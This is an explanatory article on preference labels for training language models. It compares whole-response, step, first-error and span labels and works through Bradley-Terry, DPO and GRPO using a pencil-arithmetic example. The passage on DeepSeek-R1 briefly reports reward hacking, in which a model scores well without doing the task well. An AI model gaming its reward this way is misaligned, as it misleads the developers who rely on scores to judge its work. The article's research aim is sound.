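# Whole-response versus step- and span-level preference labels in training language models

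## Preference labels at three levels of detail

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on judgements of its answers. A person, another model or a short checking program makes these judgements, and training makes answers like the ones judged good more likely. Most judgements cover a complete answer, such as that response A is better than response B or that the final result is right. They do not identify which sentence or line of working made the difference. Working this out is called credit assignment. Researchers have also collected judgements of single steps in a solution or marked stretches of text. These usually cost more to produce, and researchers disagree about how much they improve a model.

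### The pencil problem

An arithmetic problem illustrates the difference. A teacher has 24 pupils, and each needs 3 pencils. Pencils come in boxes of 8 at 5 dollars a box, the shop takes 20% off the total, and the teacher pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does the teacher get? Here are two responses, each in six steps.

| Step | Correct response | Flawed response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 × 3 = 72 pencils | 24 × 3 = 72 pencils |
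| 2 | 72 ÷ 8 = 9 boxes | 72 ÷ 8 = 9 boxes |
| 3 | 9 × 5 = 45 dollars | 9 × 5 = 45 dollars |
| 4 | 20% of 45 is 9 dollars off | 20% of 45 is 8 dollars off |
| 5 | 45 − 9 = 36 dollars to pay | 45 − 8 = 37 dollars to pay |
| 6 | 50 − 36 = 14 dollars change | 50 − 37 = 13 dollars change |

The flawed response contains only one miscalculation, at step 4. Every step before it is correct, and so is the arithmetic in the two subtractions after it.

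### What each label records

A pairwise label is a judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Here it records only that the correct response is better, and it would be the same if the flawed response had gone wrong at step 1. The label is also relative, so the flawed response might well have won, despite its miscalculation, against one that left out the discount altogether. Pairwise labels are popular because people find them easy to give, but Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that they omit both the strength of a preference and the reasons for it.

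A whole-response label applies to a complete response or a pair of complete responses. Papers also call these labels instance-level, trajectory-level or solution-level. The easiest to assign is the outcome label, which records only whether the final answer is right. The flawed response ends at 13 and the correct answer is 14, so its outcome label is "incorrect". A program can assign this label without reading the working.

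An outcome label can also pass a response whose reasoning is wrong. Suppose a third response also puts the discount at 8 dollars but then slips again and writes 45 − 8 = 36. It ends at 14 and earns the label "correct". *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often solutions reach the correct final answer despite a wrong step. Mathematically trained experts looked for the earliest error in solutions to problems of four levels of difficulty. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems much like the pencil one, 18.8% for the harder MATH set, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. So outcome labels rarely pass faulty reasoning on easy arithmetic, but they often do on the two Olympiad-level sets. The solutions came from twelve open models of 2024 or earlier, and today's rates may be quite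 different.

A step label is a judgement on one step of a response. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, released the best-known collection, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked a step positive if it was sound and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was sound but made no progress, and negative otherwise. In the flawed response, steps 1 to 3 would be positive and step 4 negative. A line that only repeated "there are 24 pupils" would be neutral. In the phase that supplied about 95% of the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step, so steps 5 and 6 would have no label.

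A first-error label gives the position of the earliest wrong step, or records that there is none. Zheng and colleagues count steps from zero and write −1 for a clean solution, so the label is 3 for the flawed response, whose error is in the fourth step, and −1 for the correct one. Lightman and colleagues observe that for a fully correct solution, a first-error label carries the same information as a verdict on the whole response, and that for an incorrect one it adds only the location of the mistake. They also argue that where no answer key exists, the two take the labeller much the same work, since judging a solution correct already means looking for its first mistake. The equivalence fails for outcome labels from an answer key, because checking only the final answer would miss the mistakes in responses like the one that reaches 14 by two errors.

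A span label marks a stretch of text as good or bad, often with a reason. On the flawed response, it might cover the words "8 dollars off", with the note "20% of 45 is 9". In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) store each mark as a category of error, a start position and an end position. A span can be much shorter than a step or run across several, and it suits essays and explanations that have no numbered steps. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) uses such marks to build a series of rewrites and takes its training examples from them.

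### What counts as a wrong step

Step 5 of the flawed response, 45 − 8 = 37, is correct as a subtraction but false as a statement about what the teacher owes. Zheng and colleagues discuss an almost identical case, in which a solution computes x = 2 where it should have x = 3 and then applies valid algebra to the wrong value. They call the correctness of such later steps "ambiguous or debatable", so their benchmark stops at the earliest error.

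*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) does label the steps after the first mistake. It first finds each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps from which a reader could verify it. A step with a fault of its own is a native error, and a step that is valid in itself but has an incorrect premise is an accumulation error. Step 5 depends on steps 3 and 4, and step 6 depends on step 5, so both are accumulation errors. Unlike discarding everything after the first mistake, this scheme can still count a later step as correct if it doesn't depend on that mistake. If the flawed response ended with the check "72 pencils for 24 pupils is 3 each", that line would depend only on step 1 and would count as correct. When models checked each step against its premises only, their accuracy at identifying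 errors rose by 6 to 16 percentage points.

*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, has a stricter rule. A later step counts as incorrect if it treats an earlier error as fact and uses it to advance the argument, and it is given the same error type as the original mistake. A step that only restates the current position, without strengthening the false conclusion, still passes. Steps 5 and 6 both use the 8 dollars, so both would fail.

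Step labels are also ambiguous in a second way, unrelated to inherited mistakes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels for a step's correctness from labels for its value, the chance that a solution continuing from there will reach the right answer. Researchers estimate value by sampling rollouts, which are continuations the model writes from a given point, and counting how many succeed. The result is a Monte Carlo step label. After "8 dollars off", most rollouts would presumably end at 13, unless the model corrected the slip. Correctness and value can also differ when a step contains no error. "72 pencils is six dozen" is true but doesn't help find the change.

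| Reading of "wrong" | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic of the step alone | wrong | right | right |
| Labelling stops at the first error | wrong | no label | no label |
| Native and accumulation errors | native error | accumulation error | accumulation error |
| Errors inherited when a step uses them | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Chance of reaching 14 | low | low | zero |

A reward based on the first row encourages the model to write steps 5 and 6, while one based on the last row discourages this. A step accuracy figure also means little unless we know which reading the labellers used.

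### Location and criterion

"Fine-grained feedback" can mean feedback that is specific about location, the part of a response being judged, or about criterion, the quality being judged, such as helpfulness, truthfulness or clarity. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, treats these as separate axes, and it is easy to vary one without the other. For example, a teacher could give the flawed response two out of five for correctness, five for clarity and five for tone without marking step 4 as wrong. A cross next to step 4 would show the location but cover only one criterion.

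The choice between whole-response, step and span labels is a question of location, but many experiments change both the location of the labels and the criteria they cover. Wu and colleagues describe their rewards as fine-grained in both respects. In their first task, reducing toxic text, toxicity is the only criterion, and they compare a reward after every sentence with one reward for the whole output. In their second, long answers to factual questions, they use separate reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, which score parts of sentences, whole sentences and the complete answer, respectively. A gain on the second task could therefore come from the extra criteria, the finer location or both.

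### From comparisons to a reward

Training on pairwise labels needs a rule that connects judgements with scores, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If the correct pencil response scores 3 and the flawed one scores 1, the model predicts that a judge will prefer the correct one 88% of the time. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same prediction, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%. The model assigns one score to each complete response and none to its individual steps.

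Nobody observes r directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. Developers take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the model to minimise −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over a set of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses with a high reward, less a penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. Wu and colleagues describe the standard method as giving the whole score to the final token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and zero to every earlier token.

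A model that scores complete responses is an outcome reward model, whether it learned from comparisons or from right-or-wrong labels. A process reward model scores each step. Lightman and colleagues train theirs to predict, at the end of each step, whether that step is correct, and they multiply the predicted probabilities to score the whole solution. Their training labels end with the first error, but the product covers every step, so the model's scores for steps 5 and 6 of the flawed response are extrapolations. This probably does little harm when the model correctly gives step 4 a low probability, because that already makes the product low.

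### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective just described, reward minus a drift penalty of strength β. For any reward r, the best possible model under that objective, π, has a known form: its probability for a response y to a prompt x is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model. Solving for the reward gives

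r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The term Z(x) is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the probabilities of the two models. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, it is

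DPO loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

averaged over the training examples. If the model starts as a copy of the reference, both logarithms are zero and every example has the same loss, log 2, or about 0.69. Training makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻, and it pushes hardest on the examples that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

Each example is a preference pair, a preferred and a rejected text for the same prompt. The loss does not require the texts to be complete responses or to differ by any particular amount. Two texts that differ only in a small edit, such as "9 dollars off" against "8 dollars off" after three identical steps, form a minimal pair. With complete responses, π(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens, so all six steps enter the loss as one quantity.

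### Reinforcement learning from final answers

Developers can do without preferences and reward models when a program can check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes such rewards. For a mathematics problem, the model must put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a rule compares it with the known solution. A second reward, of equal weight, is given for following the required format. The team chose not to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether for outcomes or for steps, because they had observed that such models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training. In reward hacking, the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task well.

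The usual way to learn from such rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or one of its relatives. Older methods train a second large network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces it with a comparison inside a group: the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. The advantage of response i is

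A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token of response i receives this same number. Some versions, including the one in Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, leave out the division. A positive advantage makes the tokens of a response more likely and a negative one makes them less likely, within limits on the size of each update.

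If three of four rollouts on the pencil problem end at 14 and the fourth is the flawed response, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct rollout has an advantage of about 0.58, and the flawed one has −1.73. That −1.73 applies equally to "8 dollars off" and "24 × 3 = 72". This may not matter much in a response of a few dozen tokens, but Zhang gives an average of about 23,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. If all four rollouts are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so there is no training signal. *VeriGate* (2026) gives this limitation as one motive for adding step-level rewards.

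*DeepSeekMath* already included a version of GRPO with step-level rewards. A process reward model scores every step of every response, and GRPO normalises these scores across the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. In a six-step response, a low score at step 4 lowers the advantages of steps 1 to 4 but doesn't affect steps 5 and 6. The advantages of those last two steps depend only on their own scores, which depend on which meaning of "wrong" the process reward model has learned.

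## What one pairwise comparison leaves out

A pairwise label on the two pencil responses leaves out where they differ in quality, why the difference matters, and how much better the winner is. A more detailed label can supply one of these without the others. For example, replacing "better" with "much better" adds the size of the difference, but not where it is or why it matters.

### Counting the bits

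Information theory gives a rough measure of how much information a label can carry. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A pairwise label has two possible values, so even a perfectly reliable one carries at most 1 bit, and less if one response was the obvious favourite.

People do not always make the same choice when they repeat a comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports about 1,000 judgements from people who compared two responses to a question they had once put to ChatGPT. One response drew on stored facts about the user and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response 51 times, or 68%. The rate was 74% when the first verdict was "much better" and 59% when it was "slightly better".

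Suppose that each person has a stable preference for every pair, and that each choice matches it with probability q, independently of the other choice. Two choices agree when both match the preference or neither does:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68, which gives q = 0.8

A label that is right 80% of the time carries

1 − [0.8 log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2)] ≈ 0.28 bits

where the bracket is the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. The same calculation gives about 0.38 bits for a "much better" and 0.13 for a "slightly better".

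These figures are rough. With only 75 judgements, sampling error could put the value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5 bits. The calculation also ignores the scale's "about the same" option, and a judge who always prefers the longer response would repeat the same choices without being a better guide to quality. The pairs were also hard to judge, because the researchers selected them for differences in the use of personal facts, which is largely a matter of taste. Judges should be more reliable when they compare a correct sum with an incorrect one, and at 95% reliability a pairwise label carries 0.71 bits.

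A first-error label on a six-step response has seven possible values, one for each step and one for "no error", so it carries at most log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. If the label is right 80% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other six values, it carries about 1.57 bits. Both figures assume that the seven values are equally likely beforehand, which is rarely true. If half of a model's responses are correct and first errors are spread evenly over the steps of the rest, a perfect label carries 2.29 bits, with 1 bit for whether the response is correct and 1.29 for where the first error is. If nine responses in ten are correct, it carries only 0.73 bits. Locating the first error therefore adds the most information when the model still fails often.

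The number of bits in a label is a limited guide to how much a model learns from it. The model is also trained on the text of the responses, and if it can already calculate percentages, it may need only one bit to identify "8 dollars off" as the problem. More bits also don't always improve accuracy. A label giving the number of commas in each response would carry several bits, but training on it would not improve the model's arithmetic.

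### Where the difference lies

Developers who want a reward for each step but have only comparisons of complete responses usually assume that a response's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards. They then fit the step rewards so that the sums explain the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. *VaDar* (2026) describes this as the most popular way to learn such rewards from data.

But many sets of step rewards have the same sum. In the earlier example, the correct pencil response scored 3 and the flawed one scored 1. That difference of 2 predicts that 88% of judges will prefer the correct response. Here are four ways to divide it among the steps. Each entry is the correct response's step reward minus the flawed response's.

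| Possible explanation | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the miscalculation matters | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Only the final answer matters | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All three steps matter equally | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| A wrong line earns extra reward | 5 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

All four predict the same 88%, including the last, which gives "45 − 8 = 37" a higher reward than "45 − 9 = 36". Steps 1 to 3 do not appear in the table because both responses contain them, so their rewards cancel, whatever they are. *R³L* (2026), a training method that compares attempts with the same beginning, relies on this and leaves the beginning out of the update because it gives no information about which attempt is better.

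Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards that fit a judgement its feasible set. The two pencil responses contain nine distinct steps between them, so a single preference imposes one inequality on nine unknown rewards. Even if we knew that exactly 88% of judges agreed, we would have one equation, and eight of the nine rewards could still take any value. Each further comparison has its own feasible set, and the true rewards must belong to all of them, so only rewards in the overlap remain possible.

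For example, suppose another response has "8 dollars off" at step 4 but still subtracts 9, so that only step 4 differs from the correct response. The first row of the table predicts that 88% of judges will prefer the correct response to this one, the second row 50%, the third 66% and the fourth 99%. If the figure is 88%, only the first row fits. The reward differences at steps 5 and 6 must then sum to zero, though each could still be nonzero.

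This inference assumes that "45 − 9 = 36" earns the same reward wherever it appears. A judge might well disagree, because the line doesn't follow from "8 dollars off". If the reward of a step can depend on everything before it, no number of comparisons between complete responses can determine the step rewards. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove this for a general class of decision problems. In a simplified version of their construction, without the discount on later rewards, each partial response gets an arbitrary number Φ, with one fixed value at the start and zero at the end. The change in Φ across each step is then added to that step's reward. Over any complete response, these additions sum to minus the starting value, so every total shifts by the same amount and no comparison changes.

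In the pencil problem, suppose the true rewards are −2 for "8 dollars off" and 0 for everything else, and Φ is 2 after steps 4 and 5 of the flawed response and 0 everywhere else. The reward of step 4 rises from −2 to 0, step 5 stays at 0, and step 6 falls from 0 to −2. This moves the entire penalty from the miscalculation to the last line, and no comparison of complete responses could reveal the change.

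Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of parts of a response would determine the reward of every possible step, provided that judges compare stretches of any length, even a single step against nothing at all, and that their mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry pattern. Nobody has such data, but the result means that judgements of steps can contain information that is absent from any number of whole-response comparisons.

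Moving reward around with Φ never changes which behaviour is best overall, so a learner that found the best behaviour would learn the same thing either way. The choice of Φ matters more when training stops short of the optimum, as it generally does, or when someone uses the step scores for diagnosis. Real reward models presumably lie between the two cases, since a neural network tends to give similar lines similar scores but can also take account of what came before.

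### Why one response won

One participant in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked when to set aside time for a presentation due the next afternoon. The first response proposed two blocks of work, an evening rehearsal, and some spare time in the morning. The second was shorter and put the main block at noon because, according to the stored facts, the user was most productive then. The participant marked the first response "much better" without explaining why. Perhaps the rehearsal was a good idea, or the longer plan looked more thorough, or the remark about noon felt presumptuous. The label would be the same in each case, although a developer would want to change the model in different ways.

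Many labels together can partly make up for the missing reasons. The researchers scored pairs of responses on twelve features and fitted a weight for each feature to 291 clear preferences. The number of headings and the length of the response had the largest weights, ahead of whether the stored facts were relevant to the question. A model built this way predicted 72.8% of the choices of people it had not learned from, compared with 55.0% for always picking the response without stored facts. The weights still leave people's reasons uncertain, since a longer answer may also be more helpful. Paired responses usually differ in irrelevant ways as well as in the intended one, as Huang and Goyal (2025) point out in *DCRM*.

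### How much better

For a single question, the size of a preference may not matter. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the model should write A. Size matters when a gain in one place has to be weighed against a loss in another. Suppose one approach to a problem always leads to B, while another leads to A half the time and C the other half. Which approach is better depends on whether the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, and the ranking alone doesn't settle that. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) similarly proves that, for summed rewards, preferences do not identify the reward unless the frequencies of people's choices reveal the relative sizes.

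A similar problem arises across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method can always find the best available model from ordinal comparisons, which record which response is better but not by how much. In their proof, training can produce only two models, which differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt and model 2 to the second. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Their comparisons are identical, so any method will choose the same model for both developers, and it will be the wrong model for one of them.

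One illustration compares two models on three prompts. The first model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The second model improves the style on the other two, which is worth 0.2 units each time. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first model's improvement is far more valuable.

The result holds only if training involves trade-offs between prompts. If training could produce a model that gave the better response to every prompt, ordinal comparisons would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum therefore looked for trade-offs in an ordinary DPO run. The average loss on 100 validation examples fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start.

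One objection is that the Bradley-Terry model already infers how much better one response is from how often people choose it. One reply is that almost everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost everyone will prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the frequencies make the two improvements look equally important. Most datasets also contain only one judgement of each pair, which gives no frequency.

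To address this, the researchers asked five labellers how much they would pay, hypothetically, to replace the worse response with the better one. The labellers priced more than 25,000 pairs and reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than a simple choice. The researchers then modified DPO so that the difference between the two implicit rewards had to match the stated price.

They tested the modified method in three ways. In the first, labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could say directly which model they preferred overall. Training with prices favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, while ordinary DPO did so in 83.3%. Ordinal labels were therefore usually good enough, and the gap comes from the 48 cases in which the two methods disagreed. In the second test, a reward model replaced the human labellers and supplied exact differences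 in reward. The modified method reached a 50% higher average reward, but human prices would be much less precise.

The third test used the human prices in ordinary training, and its results fit the theory well. On held-out pairs, DPO with prices and ordinary DPO produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. When pairs were weighted by price, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Ordinary DPO did better on pairs that differed only in style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the win rates against GPT-4 were both very low, 5.9% with prices and 3.8% without. The prices seem to have shifted training towards larger improvements without making the model right more often.

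Graded labels are a simpler source of the same kind of information. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on grades such as "slightly better" and "much better", and learns the differences in reward that mark the boundaries between grades. On new data, the models' predictions were within one grade of the human label about 85% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a short scale. Neither grades nor prices identify where in a response the error is. If a labeller would pay 10 dollars to replace the flawed pencil response with the correct one, that price gives no reason to suspect step 4 more than step 6.

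### What a large set of comparisons recovers

The ambiguity of location and the trade-offs across prompts concern what comparisons could reveal in principle. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask what standard training learns from comparisons when people's judgments may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. They start from the probability that one response will be preferred to another, for each prompt and pair of responses. Even unlimited comparisons would contain no preference information beyond these probabilities.

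A reward model that gives each response a single score often cannot reproduce people's pairwise preferences. It can do so only if the odds that y beats y′ always equal h(y)/h(y′), where h assigns each response a positive number. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 75% to 25%. The odds in each comparison are 3, so their product is 27. But the product of h(A)/h(B), h(B)/h(C) and h(C)/h(A) is always 1, so no scores can fit these preferences. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the trained model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

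Pukdee and colleagues prove that this is typical. When no scores fit the data, training finds the scores whose predictions are closest on average, with more weight on pairs that people compared more often. Collecting more data does not remove the mismatch. In a synthetic experiment with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the data broke the condition and 2.8 when the data satisfied it.

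They also show that the condition holds whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently, one from a source of good responses and the other from a source of bad ones. Pairs made by editing a bad response into a good one violate this independence, and the paper warns that the Bradley-Terry model may not suit them. This calls for caution with minimal pairs, which developers create to remove irrelevant differences. It doesn't show that the model fails for them, because independence is sufficient but not necessary for the scores to fit.

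Where the scores do fit, two properties help training find them, according to the analysis. Margin is the size of the true differences in score, and connectivity measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that will matter when the reward model is used. To test this in practice, the researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback, which covers general requests. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82.2% of the time. The two trained on mainly safety-related comparisons reached 74.0% and 74.8%, while the model trained on the fourth dataset, which had smaller margins but much higher connectivity, reached 78.4%. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that the choice of pairs can matter as much as the care taken in judging them.

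### Why developers still collect comparisons

Despite these omissions, comparing responses can be better than scoring each one. A score out of 100 has about a hundred possible values, and two scores also show which response is better. But Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that this would make scoring better only if people made the same mistakes when scoring as when comparing. Some people score generously and others harshly, and their standards can drift over time, which is a problem that direct comparison avoids.

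A later version of the study, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), reports seven experiments, each with 100 online workers who either scored items or compared them in pairs. The researchers converted the scores into comparisons, then counted mistakes or, in the two tasks without a right answer, disagreements between workers. Direct comparison had a lower error rate than scoring in every task except rating advertising taglines, where scoring was slightly better. The difference was large for judging the areas of circles (6% for comparison against 17% for scoring) and the pitch of piano notes (20% against 29%), but small for counting spelling mistakes (40% against 42%). Comparison was faster in all seven experiments, taking between 44% and 73% of the time that scoring took.

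None of these tasks involved reading two long answers from a language model. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that raters often agree more when they compare model outputs than when they score them, and attributes this to comparison being the simpler task. Comparisons can still be quite noisy, however. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found high rates of inconsistency even among qualified people when the responses were complex and of high quality, including circular preferences like the one above.

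The remaining argument is about cost. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study a case in which two AI models each guess a quantity, such as how polite a message is. An annotator can indicate which guess is closer or, at a higher price, supply the true value. They find that without true values, the final estimate does not settle on the right answer, however many preferences one buys. Whether to add preferences depends on how much information they provide for their price. By the same reasoning, the bit counts above would make a first-error label the better purchase as long as it cost less than about 5.6 times as much as a comparison. That ratio assumes that both kinds of label are right 80% of the time and that every bit is equally useful to the model.

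## How training on whole responses distributes credit and blame

A pairwise label does not mark where the error is, but training on it still raises or lowers the probability of particular tokens. In DPO, the gradient of the loss determines which tokens' probabilities rise or fall, and by how much.

### The DPO gradient, token by token

Write the DPO loss as −log σ(m), where m, the margin, is the difference between the two implicit rewards. The derivative of the loss with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model never changes, so only the two terms in π contribute. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write the result as

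∇ loss = −β c [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)], where c = σ(−m)

The factor c is the probability of the wrong ranking under the model's implicit rewards. It is 0.5 at the start of training and falls to 0.12 when the margin between those rewards reaches 2.

The gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and each training step moves against the gradient of the loss. Each step therefore pushes up every token of the preferred response with coefficient βc and pushes down every token of the rejected response with the same coefficient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that the standard method masks no tokens in either response. In the flawed pencil response, "24 × 3 = 72" and "8 dollars off" have the same coefficient, much as they have the same advantage under GRPO.

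However, tokens with equal coefficients can change by different amounts. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the push on each token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. If the model gives a token probability p, the push on its logit has size βc(1 − p). Suppose the model is 99% sure of "72" after "24 × 3 =" but gives the mistaken "8" only 20%. With β = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the push on "72" is 0.0005 and the push on "8" is 0.04, 80 times larger. So DPO has little effect on arithmetic that the model is already sure of.

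This helps, but it happens because the model was uncertain, not because it made a mistake. A harmless opening word with a probability of 30% would get a push of 0.035, almost as large as the one on the mistake.

### Does DPO punish the correct steps before an error?

DPO can punish the correct steps that come before an error, depending on how the preferred and rejected responses are worded. This is a common complaint about the method.

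In the pencil example, steps 1 to 3 are identical, word for word. Their log-probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the context is the same both times, so the two terms cancel exactly:

log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = log π("9 dollars off …" | x, steps 1–3) − log π("8 dollars off …" | x, steps 1–3)

The same happens in the reference model. The opening of step 4, "20% of 45 is", also cancels, so the first token with any effect is the "9" or the "8". The complaint is therefore wrong for pairs like this one.

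*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) trains reasoning models on pairs of solutions that branch from a shared opening, and masks the opening so that it doesn't contribute to the gradient. Masking makes no difference with the ordinary DPO loss, because the opening's contribution is already zero. It could matter with a loss that averages over tokens, because the two copies of the opening would have different weights whenever the responses differed in length.

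Cancellation stops at the first difference, even where the wording matches again. "Dollars off" appears in both responses, but it follows a 9 in one and an 8 in the other, so the model computes two different probabilities. Steps 5 and 6 of the flawed response also get the full downward coefficient, so training makes "45 − 8 = 37" less likely after "8 dollars off", although the subtraction is valid. When the responses share an opening, any misplaced blame therefore falls on the steps after the error.

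Now suppose that the model sampled the two responses separately, and that the flawed one begins "Each of the 24 pupils needs 3 pencils, so that makes 72". This is as correct as "24 × 3 = 72 pencils", but the updates no longer cancel, and training pushes down the probability of every token in it, so the complaint is right in this case. The push mostly affects the wording, because "Each" was one of several plausible openings, while "72" was nearly certain by the time the model reached it.

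| Part of the pair | Coefficient if steps 1–3 match exactly | Coefficient if they are worded differently |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–3, preferred response | 0 | +βc |
| Steps 1–3, rejected response | 0 | −βc |
| The mistaken "8" | −βc | −βc |
| Steps 5–6, rejected response | −βc | −βc |

The two responses in a pair are usually sampled separately. The token-weighting experiments described below, for instance, draw five responses to each prompt and pair the best with the worst. A wording unrelated to correctness should appear in preferred responses about as often as in rejected ones, so over many pairs the updates to its probability are mostly noise. Step-DPO and related methods avoid this noise by comparing single steps that follow the same opening.

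The probability of an opening can change even when its terms cancel in the loss, because all the tokens depend on the same network weights. Lowering the probability of "8" after "20% of 45 is" may also lower the probability of the 8 in "72 ÷ 8 = 9 boxes", a correct step in both responses. The loss has no term that resists this change. Yuan and colleagues prove that the probabilities of tokens before a difference stay the same, to a first approximation, but they assume that each position has its own adjustable probabilities, which rules out this kind of spillover.

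### When the preferred response becomes less likely too

DPO rewards a larger margin between the preferred and rejected responses, and that margin can grow while both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. The lost probability goes to other responses. The displacement is benign if those are about as good as the preferred response, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

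Yuan and colleagues derive the condition for one small training step. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and C for a positive constant. Then

change in log π(y⁺|x) ≈ C (‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩)

change in log π(y⁻|x) ≈ C (⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖²)

The inner product ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is large when changes that make one response more likely also make the other more likely. The preferred response loses probability whenever this product exceeds ‖g⁺‖². Suppose g⁺ has length 2, g⁻ has length 3, and their cosine similarity is 0.9, so their inner product is 5.4. In units of C, the preferred log-probability changes by 4 − 5.4 = −1.4 and the rejected one by 5.4 − 9 = −3.6. The margin grows by 2.2 and the loss falls, but the model becomes less likely to write the preferred response.

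Similar responses tend to have similar gradients, which is a concern when the preferred and rejected responses are nearly identical, such as "20% of 45 is 9 dollars off" and "20% of 45 is 8 dollars off". Yuan and colleagues analyse pairs that differ in one token and find that training makes the correct token, here "9", more likely as intended, but makes the identical words after it less likely in the preferred response. Training pushes the probability of "dollars off" up after the 9 and down after the 8, and the contexts are so alike that the two pushes largely affect the same predictions. The proof assumes that the model was less sure of these words after the 8 than after the 9, which is plausible and makes the downward push larger.

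The prediction was tested by training GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, to classify the sentiment of tweets. When the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", training made the preferred one more likely. When both continued with "sentiment", training made the preferred one less likely, and its probability fell further when both ended with "sentiment based on my judgement".

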